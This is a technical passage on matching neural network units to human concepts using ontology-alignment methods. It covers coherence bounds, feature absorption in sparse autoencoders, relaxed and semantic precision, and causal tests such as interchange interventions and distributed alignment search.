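| Proposed match | Name similarity | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Document – Documents | 0.88 | yes |
| Reviewer – Review | 0.75 | no |
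| hasWritten – writtenBy | 0.70 | no |
| PaperReview – Review | 0.54 | yes |

If each element can have only one partner, choosing by similarity gives the first three matches, two of which are wrong. In the first ontology, a reviewer is a person and no person is a document, while in the second, a review is a document, so accepting the top two matches would make every reviewer both a person and a document. The third match causes a similar contradiction, because whatever has written something is a reviewer in the first ontology, and whatever is "written by" someone is a paper in the second. The first and last matches form the contradiction-free set with the highest total similarity, 0.88 + 0.54 = 1.42. These are the two correct matches, even though "PaperReview–Review" had the lowest score of the four.

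Niepert and colleagues tested such rules on 21 pairs of conference ontologies. Forbidding contradictions raised the average F-measure by up to 6% when the matcher accepted weak name similarities. It made almost no difference when the matcher accepted only near-identical names, because there were few wrong matches to remove. Adding a softer rule, which penalises an alignment if one concept is narrower than another in the first ontology but their counterparts in the second have no such relation, gave a further gain of up to 6%. Their best average F-measure was 0.63, compared with 0.56 for the best system in the 2009 OAEI campaign.

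### An upper bound on alignment precision

Contradictions can also limit how good an alignment could possibly be, without anyone knowing the right answers. The result comes from Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2008), in *Incoherence as a Basis for Measuring the Quality of Ontology Mappings*. Let M be a proposed alignment with |M| correspondences, and let k be the smallest number of them whose removal makes the alignment coherent. Then

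alignment precision ≤ 1 − k/|M|

provided that the true alignment, R, is coherent. The proof is short:

1. The correct correspondences in M are those that are also in R. Call this set M ∩ R.
2. R is coherent, and removing correspondences can't create a contradiction, so M ∩ R is coherent too.
3. By the definition of k, the largest coherent subset of M has |M| − k members. M ∩ R is a coherent subset of M, so it has at most |M| − k members.
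4. Alignment precision is the size of M ∩ R divided by |M|, so it is at most (|M| − k)/|M| = 1 − k/|M|.

Suppose the company proposes five matches: medical advice with unit A, dosage instructions with B, veterinary advice with V, recipes with F, and legal advice with L. In its ontology, dosage instructions are medical advice, no text is both medical and veterinary advice, and no recipe is legal advice. The company then finds that every text that activates B also activates V, and every text that activates F also activates L.

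If the dosage and veterinary matches were both right, dosage instructions would be both medical and veterinary advice, which the ontology forbids. The matches for recipes and legal advice conflict in the same way. Resolving both conflicts requires removing a minimum of two of the five matches, one from each conflicting pair, so k = 2 and the alignment precision is at most 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

The calculation doesn't identify the two wrong matches or provide a lower bound. The match for medical advice could be wrong even though it isn't part of any contradiction. An alignment with no contradictions has k = 0, which gives a bound of 1 and so rules nothing out. Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt report that in early experiments the bound varied strongly and was useful for filtering out very imprecise alignments. Finding k exactly is computationally hard (NP-complete), though they expected it to be manageable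 for small and medium-sized ontologies.

In a later dissertation, *Alignment Incoherence in Ontology Matching*, Meilicke (2011) found that accounting for contradictions improved precision and that an alignment could be made coherent without lowering its quality.

### Whether the bound holds for a network

It is reasonable to assume that the true alignment between two ontologies is coherent, because people wrote both, and an expert who noticed that a set of matches implied a contradiction would not accept all of them. A network's units need not satisfy human axioms, so the assumption needs a separate argument for a network.

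The bound does hold under a strict standard, where the company counts a match as correct only if the unit is active on exactly the texts that show the concept. Suppose also that the ontology's statements are true of the probing set, and that every concept and unit has at least one text there. Then the correct matches can't contradict each other, because the human relations and the measured relations describe the same sets of texts. But hardly any real unit would meet this standard, so low precision is no surprise.

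The bound can fail under a more tolerant standard. Suppose units A and V are good but imperfect counterparts of medical and veterinary advice, and the company accepts both matches. A few texts about giving human painkillers to a dog activate both units. A third unit, P, is active only on those texts, so the company records P as narrower than A and narrower than V. Once it adds the two matches, P becomes impossible, because no text is supposed to be both medical and veterinary advice. Removing either match resolves the contradiction, so k = 1 and the formula gives a maximum precision of 0.5. But both matches are correct by the company's standard, so the precision is 1.

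The network may also have learned categories that differ from the human ones. An image network might group whales with fish, so that every picture that activates its whale unit also activates its fish unit. Matching these units to the human concepts "whale" and "fish" then contradicts the statement that no mammal is a fish. This contradiction reflects how the network groups animals, and deleting one of the matches to resolve it would hide that.

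The company should therefore read the texts involved whenever it finds a contradiction. They will usually show whether a match is wrong, a unit is a little noisy or the network classifies things differently. For choosing between candidate units, the softer rules that Niepert and colleagues used seem better suited to networks, because they count a contradiction against an alignment without forbidding it.

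### Matching by relations alone

Some matchers use no names and no shared items, only the relations within each vocabulary. Kang and Naughton (2003), in *On Schema Matching with Opaque Column Names and Data Values*, designed one for databases in which both the column names and the values are unreadable codes. First, it measures how strongly each pair of columns in a table depend on each other, using mutual information:

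I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. This is zero if the columns are independent, and it doesn't change if someone replaces every value with a code. For example, a person's city and postcode depend strongly on each other however a database encodes them. The matcher then draws each table as a graph, with columns as nodes and mutual information on the edges, and looks for the pairing of nodes that makes the two graphs most alike.

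Quite different columns can have similar mutual information, so *PRISMA* (Hellenberg, Mahling and colleagues) adds functional dependencies, in which one set of columns fully determines another column. In their example, a school database lists classes, teachers and students, and each class has one teacher. An encrypted copy has four columns named A1 to A4. Leaving aside columns that are unique in every row, each table contains just one dependency. Class determines teacher in the original, and A1 determines A2 in the copy. Because the dependency has a direction, this matches A1 to class and A2 to teacher.

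The same approach could work on a network, with units replacing the columns of one table and concept labels replacing the columns of the other. Its practical advantage is that no text would need both a label and an activation, so the company could measure the relations between concepts on one collection of labelled texts and the relations between units on another.

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) studied how much information the relations between concepts carry. They took the same concepts from collections of text, images and audio, and computed the similarities between them within each collection. They then measured how well the two sets of similarities agreed under any proposed mapping between two collections. For example, if "grass" is closer to "rabbit" than to "owl" in text, it should also be closer to "rabbit" in images.

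The question was whether mappings with better agreement also had more concepts right. For text and images, the correlation between the two depended heavily on the number of concepts:

| Number of concepts | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

Relations between concepts are close to useless for matching ten concepts but a good guide for matching a hundred. A company with 50 concepts would be somewhere in between. These results come from mappings that the researchers sampled at each level of accuracy, so they don't show that a search would find the best mapping. There are n! ways to pair n concepts one-to-one, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴ for 50 concepts. Most of the analysis also used image data that people had annotated, so human concepts had already shaped both sides of the mapping.

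Relations are much better for finding the right group of concepts than the exact concept. Swapping two concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered the agreement by 1.31% on average, compared with only 0.16% for two from the same group, such as a pear and an apple. Roads and Love also found "misleading mappings", which contain errors but agree better than the correct mapping. For medical advice, the likely mistake would be choosing a unit for another kind of health text, which is the error the company most wants to avoid.

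Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested matching by relations inside neural networks. The networks recognise handwritten digits and have ten output neurons, one per digit. Lässig shuffled these neurons and tried to recover which neuron represented which digit from the angles between their incoming weights. The reference was the average pattern of angles in five networks whose neuron order was known. For each of ten test networks, a program tried all 3,628,800 orderings and chose the one whose angles were closest to the reference.

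This method identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training. In networks with ordinary training it identified 38%, compared with 10% for guessing, although both kinds recognised digits about equally well. In an ordinarily trained network that Lässig examined closely, the true ordering was only slightly closer to the reference than the wrong ones were. A model's performance is therefore a poor guide to whether its relations are distinctive enough for matching.

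The 100% result also comes from an easier problem than the company's. Lässig compared networks trained on the same task, and every neuron had a counterpart. A human ontology might have a different pattern of similarities from the model's, and many of its concepts may have no counterpart in the model.

### When a symmetry leaves two answers

When Lässig used only two output neurons, the method did no better than guessing, even in the dropout networks. Swapping the two neurons doesn't change the similarity between them.

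The same thing can happen with more concepts. Suppose the company replaces "more general than" with a plain similarity score. Health information and medical advice have a similarity of 0.6, medical advice and dosage instructions also have 0.6, and health information and dosage instructions have 0.3. The units show the same pattern:

| Alignment | Health–advice (0.6) | Advice–dosage (0.6) | Health–dosage (0.3) |
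|---|---|---|---|
| health–C, advice–A, dosage–B | C and A: 0.6 | A and B: 0.6 | C and B: 0.3 |
| health–B, advice–A, dosage–C | B and A: 0.6 | A and C: 0.6 | B and C: 0.3 |

Both alignments fit perfectly. Medical advice goes with unit A in each, but nothing in the similarities determines whether the broad unit C stands for health information or for dosage instructions. In general, if some rearrangement π of the concepts leaves every similarity unchanged, so that

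s(π(i), π(j)) = s(i, j) for all concepts i and j

then applying π before any alignment gives another with exactly the same score. If all the concepts are equally similar to each other, every one-to-one alignment ties. More texts would make the similarities more precise without breaking the tie. Identifiability theorems state conditions under which data do leave only one answer.

Breaking a tie requires a different kind of information. In the similarity flooding example, the direction of "more general than" was enough. Frequency would also work here, since C is active on 2,000 texts and B on only 100. A few labelled examples of dosage instructions would work too, because one known match determines the others in this chain.

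Exact symmetries are probably rare in real data, but near-symmetries, like that of pears and apples, are not. A company that matches concepts by their relations should therefore compare the two highest-scoring alignments. If their scores are almost equal, it should label some texts for the concepts that the two alignments match differently.

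## Deciding what relation holds when the overlap is partial

The unit that best matches a concept rarely picks out exactly the same texts as the concept, so the company has to decide which relation r holds between them to record the match as a correspondence.

*Description of alignment evaluation and benchmarking results* (Shvaiko, Euzenat and colleagues, 2007) defines four relations between concepts by comparing their extensions. Two concepts are equivalent if their extensions are equal and disjoint if their extensions share nothing. If one concept's extension lies inside the other's, the first concept is narrower and the second is broader. Any other pair overlaps partially.

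Applied strictly, these definitions would make almost every unit an overlap, because one stray activation breaks an inclusion. The company needs tolerances, and it can apply them to the unit's precision and recall. A precision of 1 means that the unit's extension lies inside the concept's, and a recall of 1 means the reverse. With tolerances chosen for illustration, the procedure could be:

1. Fix the tolerances and the unit's activation threshold before looking at the scores.
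2. If both rates are at most 0.01, record the pair as disjoint, provided that chance alone would give at least ten shared texts. Otherwise record it as unknown.
3. If precision is below 0.08, twice the share of texts with the concept, record no relation.
4. Compare both rates with 0.9. If both reach it, the unit is equivalent to the concept. If only precision does, the unit is narrower. If only recall does, the unit is broader. If neither does, the two overlap.

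Steps 2 and 3 guard against trivial results. A unit active on 50 texts would share only two with the concept by chance, so sharing none is weak evidence that the unit and the concept are disjoint. A unit active on every text has a recall of 1, and without step 3 it would count as broader than every concept.

By this procedure, unit B is narrower than medical advice (precision 1, recall 0.25), unit C is broader (precision 0.20, recall 1), and unit A overlaps it (precision 0.64, recall 0.80). The result for A is fragile, because A would be broader with a tolerance of 0.8 instead of 0.9. A would also be broader at the low activation threshold tried earlier and narrower at the high one, so the relation describes a unit at a particular threshold.

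A single similarity score can't replace this decision. These three invented units all have an IoU of 0.25:

| Active texts | Of these, with the concept | Precision | Recall | Relation to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.25 | narrower |
| 1,600 | 400 | 0.25 | 1 | broader |
| 400 | 160 | 0.40 | 0.40 | overlapping |

When the first unit is active, the text gives medical advice. When the second is inactive, the text doesn't. The third supports neither conclusion.

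Ontology matchers have often ignored these distinctions. *Recommendations for Better Quality Ontology Matching Evaluations* (Autayeu, Maltese and Andrews, 2010) reports that evaluations usually checked only whether a matcher had linked two concepts, and that people who build reference alignments often confuse overlap with disjointness. In the paper's example, one catalogue has a category for babies, and another has a category for cars with a subcategory for baby products. Babies and cars look unrelated, but the two categories overlap because they share that subcategory.

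### Combining several units

A concept can also correspond to several units together. Suppose three more units each cover a different 90 of the remaining positive texts, without false activations. If the company counts a text as positive whenever B or any of the three is active, it finds 100 + 270 = 370 of the 400 positive texts. Precision is 1, and recall and IoU are both 0.925, so the combination passes as equivalent to the concept. A search for the best single unit would have returned A instead, because none of the four units in the combination has an IoU above 0.25.

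Joining units with OR never lowers recall, but it adds their false activations. If each of the three extra units had 60 of its own, precision would fall to 370/550, or 0.67. AND NOT can remove false activations from a broad unit. Suppose another unit is active on 1,500 of C's 1,600 false positives and on 20 of its true positives. The combination "C AND NOT that unit" is active on 480 texts, 380 of which show the concept, so IoU rises from 0.20 to 0.76.

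Ontology-matching researchers call a match to such an expression a complex correspondence. For example, one shop's category Publication might equal another's Book OR Magazine. Exmo, Euzenat's research group, has catalogued typical patterns of complex correspondence and used them to guide matchers.

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) worked in the opposite direction from the company, keeping a neuron fixed and searching for logical combinations of human concepts to describe it. They studied 512 neurons in an image network that recognises scenes, counting each neuron as active on its top 0.5% of image locations. They started with 1,105 labelled concepts, extended the best formulas with AND, OR and NOT, and kept the ten with the highest IoU at each step.

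The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula that listed pitches, courts and baseball fields and excluded football fields raised the IoU to 0.17.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Some meaningful combinations were hard to recognise from the formula. For example, "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a detector of vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) lets users add missing concepts, which a model then marks in the images.

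The improvement is real but modest. An average IoU of 0.099 is far from equivalence, and a longer formula can fit noise more easily. A high score can also be uninformative. In a network that compares pairs of sentences, one neuron's formula had an IoU of 0.59. The formula required the first sentence to contain a noun and the second not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Almost any pair of sentences meets those conditions, and Mu and Andreas did not consider the neuron well explained.

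The formulas also cover only part of a neuron's behaviour. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that the original method uses only the highest activations, and they find a separate formula for each range of activation. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* notes that the search can also miss the best formula because it discards most candidates at each step. An exhaustive search takes a lot of computation. With 16,000 features and three connectives, that paper's counting formula gives about 768 million formulas of one or two features. Having so many candidates also makes a chance fit more likely.

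### Feature splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders often divide a concept among several features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* with a concept whose labels are certain, the first letter of a word. They used the language model Gemma-2-2B and its Gemma Scope autoencoders.

In one autoencoder, researchers found no single feature for "starts with L". One feature responded to lowercase "l" and another to uppercase "L". They call this feature splitting, and it does little harm because combining the features with OR recovers the concept. To detect it, they trained a probe on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split.

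Feature absorption is harder to notice. One feature appeared to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81, but it stayed inactive on the word "short". A second feature, specific to "short", was active instead. When the researchers set this second feature to zero, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they zeroed any other feature. The effect disappeared if they first removed the "starts with S" component from the second feature, so the feature for "short" also carried the information about the first letter.

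The cause is the training penalty on active features. Representing "short" with both features uses two activations, but if the specific feature includes the general information, the autoencoder can reconstruct the same activity with one. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a small artificial example where a general feature was present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The autoencoder learned a "general" feature that switched off whenever the specific one was present. It had perfect precision, but its recall was only 20/25, or 0.8.

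Now suppose that 100 of the company's 400 positive texts contain dosage instructions, and that a dosage feature has absorbed medical advice on those texts. The main feature for medical advice then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, so the procedure records it as narrower. The feature is active on a narrower set of texts, but the only concept that fits that set is "medical advice except about doses", which is not a natural concept. The two features are also never active together, although the ontology places dosage instructions under medical advice. A matcher that relies on relations between units could therefore reject both matches.

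When a unit has high precision and middling recall, the company should therefore read the texts the unit misses and check which other features are active on them. If one specific feature covers most of the misses, combining it with the unit using OR may repair the match.

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active features per token. Fewer active features also tended to give high precision and low recall, and more active features the reverse. The autoencoder's settings can therefore affect whether the company finds a narrower or broader unit.

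Their measure counts a case only if all the main features are inactive and one other feature has by far the largest effect on the answer. It misses cases where several features share the absorbed information, so they think it probably underestimates absorption. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports absorption scores of 36.3 and 33.1 for autoencoders at two layers of Gemma-2-2B, where lower is better. The scores vary by about 20 points in either direction, so a company could not correct for absorption by assuming a fixed rate.

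Matryoshka autoencoders are the best-known attempt at a remedy. They train nested dictionaries of increasing size, which encourages the smallest to keep the general features. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they substantially reduce absorption and splitting on a standard benchmark but don't guarantee the same features from one training run to the next. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested several types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered those features best but reconstructed the data poorly.

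*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of autoencoder on images. It measured how often a general feature was active when a more specific one was, and whether the two rose and fell together. Matryoshka training improved the first measure, but when both features were active, a stronger specific feature still tended to suppress the general one. Grandien and colleagues call this weaker kind of absorption soft absorption. If a company sets its threshold above zero, the weakened activation can fall below it and become a miss.

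Most of the evidence on absorption in language models comes from spelling. It is not known whether absorption is as common for a concept like "gives medical advice", which depends on a whole reply. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that most of the benchmark scores he tested could not reliably separate similar autoencoders, though he did not test the absorption score.

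The word "absorption" has a second meaning that leads to a different relation. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for a general feature that replaces the specific ones. In their model, k specific concepts are present at once, each active feature costs λ, and α is the size of the part that distinguishes each specific concept from the general one. Using k specific features costs kλ. Using only the general feature costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The general feature alone is cheaper when

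λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For two concepts the boundary is 2α², and for four it is about 1.33α². If only one concept is present, using the general feature alone never gives a lower loss. Autoencoders that Zhang and colleagues trained on artificial data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. A company looking for "dosage instructions" in such a dictionary might find only a broader unit for medical advice.

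### Credit for near misses

A company that matches many concepts also needs to score the whole alignment. Ordinary alignment precision and recall give no credit for matching a unit to a slightly wrong concept. Ehrig and Euzenat (2005), in *Relaxed Precision and Recall for Ontology Matching*, replace the number of exact matches with a sum of proximities, ω:

relaxed precision = ω / (number of proposed matches)

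relaxed recall = ω / (number of reference matches)

In the simplest version, an exact match adds 1 to ω and a match to a direct parent or child of the correct concept adds 0.5. Another version uses different credits for precision and recall. Suppose the company proposes four matches, and somebody knows the correct concept for each unit:

| Proposed match | Correct concept | Exact | Simple relaxed | For precision | For recall |
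|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| legal advice – L | legal advice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| medical advice – B | dosage instructions (narrower) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| recipes – F | food (broader) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| veterinary advice – K | French grammar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

If the company uses unit B to retrieve medical advice, it gets only dosage instructions. These are all medical advice, so the match gets full credit for precision, but it gets half credit for recall because it misses the other advice. Unit F retrieves all the medical advice but also other text, so it gets full credit for recall and loses credit for precision.

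In Ehrig and Euzenat's example, a reasonable alignment and an obviously wrong one both have an exact precision of 0.2. Relaxed versions of precision raise the reasonable alignment's score to between 0.4 and 0.5 and leave the wrong one's at 0.2. The weights are a matter of choice, and Ehrig and Euzenat call for a more principled way to set them. Isaac and colleagues made a similar choice in their library study when they counted related terms as correct.

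### Credit for implied matches

Two alignments can also say the same thing in different words. Euzenat (2007), in *Semantic Precision and Recall for Ontology Alignment Evaluation*, points out that a fully correct alignment can have low precision for this reason. His measures use logical consequences. If A is the proposed alignment, R is the reference, and Cn(X) is everything that follows from X together with the two ontologies, then

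semantic precision = |A ∩ Cn(R)| / |A|

semantic recall = |Cn(A) ∩ R| / |R|

Suppose the reference has two matches, "medical advice equals M" and "dosage instructions equals B", where M is some well-matched unit. Here are four possible proposals:

| Proposal | Exact precision | Semantic precision | Semantic recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| M is at least as broad as medical advice, and at least as narrow | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
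| Dosage instructions is narrower than M | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Medical advice equals B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B is narrower than medical advice | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two proposals pair the same concept with the same unit. The company gets credit only when it states the right relation between them. Under relaxed precision, it would also get credit for falsely claiming that the concept and unit are equal.

David and Euzenat (2008), in *On fixing semantic alignment evaluation measures*, criticise both kinds of measure. Relaxed scores don't account for what an alignment means, and semantic scores depend on how it is written. For instance, an alignment with one correct equivalence and one wrong match has a semantic precision of 1/2. If the company splits the equivalence into its two directions, the score rises to 2/3. Adding the implied match for dosage instructions raises it to 3/4, although neither change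 adds information.

One remedy David and Euzenat propose is to count all the consequences on both sides, within a limited set of possible correspondences. Autayeu and colleagues likewise recommend adding every implied match to both the proposal and the reference before scoring. When they did this for one pair of art vocabularies, the same matcher's precision rose from 4.9% to 45.4% and its recall from 20% to 42.1%. Such scores can be compared only if everyone prepares the alignments in the same way.

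Implied matches are less safe in a neural network, because inclusions that hold only within a tolerance do not combine like logical ones. Suppose M has a recall of 0.9 for medical advice, so it misses 40 of the 400 positive texts. If exactly 40 texts contain dosage instructions, M could miss all of them, yet the match "dosage instructions is narrower than M" would still get full credit under semantic precision. Absorption can produce this pattern, so the company should measure implied matches on labelled texts before counting them as correct.

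### When nothing is close enough

If no unit or combination reaches the tolerance for equivalence, the company should report that it found no equivalent and list the layers, types of unit and combinations it searched, along with the thresholds. It should also report the best narrower and broader units, with their four-cell tables.

Those two units can be useful together. In the running example, B is active on 100 texts, all of which contain medical advice, and C is inactive on 8,000 texts, none of which do. Human reviewers would have to read only the remaining 1,900 texts to find the other 300 cases.

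The report should also distinguish "no equivalent found" from "the model does not represent this concept". The earlier comparison with a linear probe and an untrained model helps tell them apart. Even if the probe also fails, the company should check the labels and other layers before concluding that the concept is absent.

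## Testing whether the model uses the matched concept

A unit can match a concept perfectly and still have no influence on what the model does. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model with an added neuron that is +1 when the subject of a sentence is female and −1 when it is male, and that has no outgoing connections. The neuron's precision and recall for "female subject" are both 1, but adding it doesn't change the model's output on any input. Similarity measures and relations between units would all favour this neuron, because they depend only on when a unit is active.

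A unit that the model doesn't use may still be good enough for an alarm. But if the company wants to know what its model does with the concept, or to change the model's behaviour by editing the unit, it needs a causal test.

A causal test measures whether the network relies on the matched unit. Ontology matching has no direct counterpart, because vocabularies don't compute anything. The closest method is to score an alignment by how well it serves a task. For example, the online shop that bought a competitor could count how many customer searches return the right products under each proposed alignment, which would measure how useful each alignment is to the shop.

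### Swapping a value between two runs

The standard causal test is an interchange intervention. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, illustrates it with addition. The hypothesis is that the model computes whether to carry a one and that a particular unit holds the result.

1. Run the model on a base input, "17 + 25". The ones digits add up to 12, so there is a carry, and the model answers 42.
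2. Run it on a source input, "30 + 47". There is no carry here. Record the unit's value.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the unit's value with the recorded one and let the model finish.
4. Compare the answer with the hypothesis. Without the carry, 17 + 25 would come out as 32.

If the model answers 32, that supports the match. If it still answers 42, the unit had no effect on this sum. If it answers 77, the swap transferred the whole answer instead of just the carry.

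The company's labels aren't enough for this test, because they don't include any prediction about behaviour. Suppose the model usually ends a reply with "please see a doctor" if the reply gives medical advice, and with an ordinary sign-off otherwise. The company can then hypothesise that unit A controls the ending and swap its value between draft replies:

| Base draft | Source draft | Predicted ending | Ending after the swap | Match |
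|---|---|---|---|---|
| advice on headaches | delivery times | ordinary | ordinary | yes |
| returns policy | advice on a rash | doctor | ordinary | no |
| advice on sleep | advice on a cough | doctor | doctor | yes |
| opening hours | gift cards | ordinary | ordinary | yes |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model's output is what the hypothesis predicts:

accuracy = (swaps with the predicted output) / (all swaps)

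Unit A scores 3/4 here, but a unit with no effect would score 2/4, because the predicted result in the last two rows is no change. Unit A matches the prediction in only one of the two rows where a change is predicted. The company should therefore report scores separately for pairs with a predicted change and pairs without one.

The test should also check that a swap changes nothing else. Copying the model's entire activity from one run to the other would probably produce the right ending every time, but it might also change the reply's language or topic. The RAVEL benchmark measures this with facts about cities. If a researcher swaps the continent of Paris for that of Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. As *HyperDAS* (2025) explains, RAVEL's "cause" score is the share of swaps that change the targeted fact, and its "isolation" score is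 the share that leave an untargeted fact unchanged. The final score is their average, so a method whose swaps always change everything scores 1 and 0, for a final score of 0.5.

### Learning which direction to swap

The concept may lie along a direction that no neuron or autoencoder feature follows. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions. For a direction w of length 1, base activity b and source activity s, the swap is

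new activity = b + (w·s − w·b) w

The swap gives the base run the source's value along w and leaves the activity at right angles to w unchanged. For example, suppose a layer has only two numbers, with w = (0.6, 0.8), base activity b = (2, 1) and source activity s = (1, 8). The value along w is 2 for the base and 7 for the source, so the swap adds 5w = (3, 4) to b, and the new activity is (5, 5).

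DAS starts from a random direction w, performs many swaps, and adjusts w by gradient descent until the outputs agree with the hypothesis as often as possible. The researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs. A probe learns its direction from labels of the input, while DAS learns from the model's outputs after each swap. If a concept needs several directions, DAS can swap them together. In the original method, researchers had to search by hand for the right number of directions, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number.

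In the first experiments, DAS found perfect matches for two concepts, whether two objects are equal and whether one word entails another. But Geiger, Wu and colleagues could break the representation of entailment down into representations of the individual words, so the perfect score did not show that the network treated entailment as a single concept.

The state (5, 5) in the example also shows a weakness of the method. It combines parts of two runs, and the model might never reach it on a real input. Behaviour in such a state may reveal little about how the model normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem.

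### Results on swapping

Mueller and colleagues compared several kinds of unit on the same tasks. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1 8B, in percent, at the best-performing layer. The first three rows come from RAVEL. The concept in the fourth row is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

| Concept | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Entire activity |
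|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Country of a city | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| Language of a city | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 |
| Position of the answer | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Carry in addition | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

DAS did best on all five, as expected, since it is the only method that fits its directions to the hypothesis. In an earlier study, *RAVEL* (2024), a version of DAS also did best. Autoencoder features did worse than plain neurons, even though the researchers chose both with the same procedure, which learns from the swaps which units to include. For the answer's position, features did worse than copying the entire activity.

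Choosing the best layer raises these scores. Averaged over layers, DAS scores 77% instead of 91% on answer position and 54% instead of 65% on the carry. Mueller and colleagues also used only inputs that the model answered correctly, so the results don't show how the model makes mistakes. The methods could swap many units at once, so a single unit like A would probably score lower.

High accuracy can also be uninformative when the concept is close to the output. When Mueller and colleagues targeted the final answer to a multiple-choice question instead of its position, copying the entire activity reached 100% in Llama at the best layer. This shows only that the answer is somewhere in the activity at that layer.

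### Results on steering

Steering is a cruder causal test. The researcher sets a unit to a high value, rather than copying a value from another run, and checks whether the model starts to write about the concept. AxBench has a language model rate each text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The probe direction scored well below the difference-in-means direction on this measure, although the two detected concepts equally well.

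Jørgensen and Hansen found a closer link between detection and steering. They normally discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, but steering got only modestly worse when they dropped this filter and selected features only by how well they detected a tag. Randomly sampled features with their published descriptions still steered about as badly as AxBench had reported, so the choice of features and labels seems to explain most of the improvement. These results are encouraging for a company that has only tested detection, although Jørgensen and Hansen steered with only their strongest matches.

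The autoencoder results from the two benchmarks are compatible, because any strong push towards a topic can score well on steering, while a swap has to produce one specific answer and leave other facts unchanged. Steering is also weaker evidence of how the model normally works, since a strong enough push along a direction might make the model write about baseball even if it doesn't use that direction to do so without steering. Steering with features still controls output less well than asking for the topic in the prompt.

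### A flexible enough map can match anything

DAS only rotates the activity, so it can find a concept only along straight directions. Some networks may store concepts in more complicated ways, which is a reason to allow nonlinear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, the test becomes trivial. Every algorithm that solves a task then matches every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

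1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activity.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activity that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's intermediate steps.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The proof relies on the activity at any layer identifying the input exactly. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute the algorithm's answer after a swap and choose activity that makes the network output it. Because the map does this computation, the network only has to be able to produce each output. The second and third assumptions are idealisations, though the paper argues that real networks come close to both.

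The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that can't do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The researchers hypothesized that the model keeps track of the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, they reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. They also reached over 80% on a smaller network with random weights, whose task was to compare pairs of objects.

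Linear maps were more informative. On the names task, they came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't use it to formally justify preferring linear maps. The same question came up with probes, because a flexible classifier may compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the network.

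### What the replies add

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from examples. In another experiment, Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another. The nonlinear map now failed on the random network but was still perfect on the trained one, where the linear map still did reasonably well. The match with the random network had apparently depended on testing the map on the same names used to train it.

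In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, every such network implements every such algorithm. But they argue mainly that a good explanation should also generalise, predicting what the network does on new inputs and after further training, and that an arbitrary map gives little reason to expect this. They also note that no one had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a variable of this kind nonlinearly, which makes linear maps a sensible place to start.

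The reply helps the company more than the theorem hurts it, because it gives the company a prediction it can test directly. If unit A controls how the model ends replies about headaches, the same unit should, without refitting, control how the model ends replies about rashes, in other languages and for other products.

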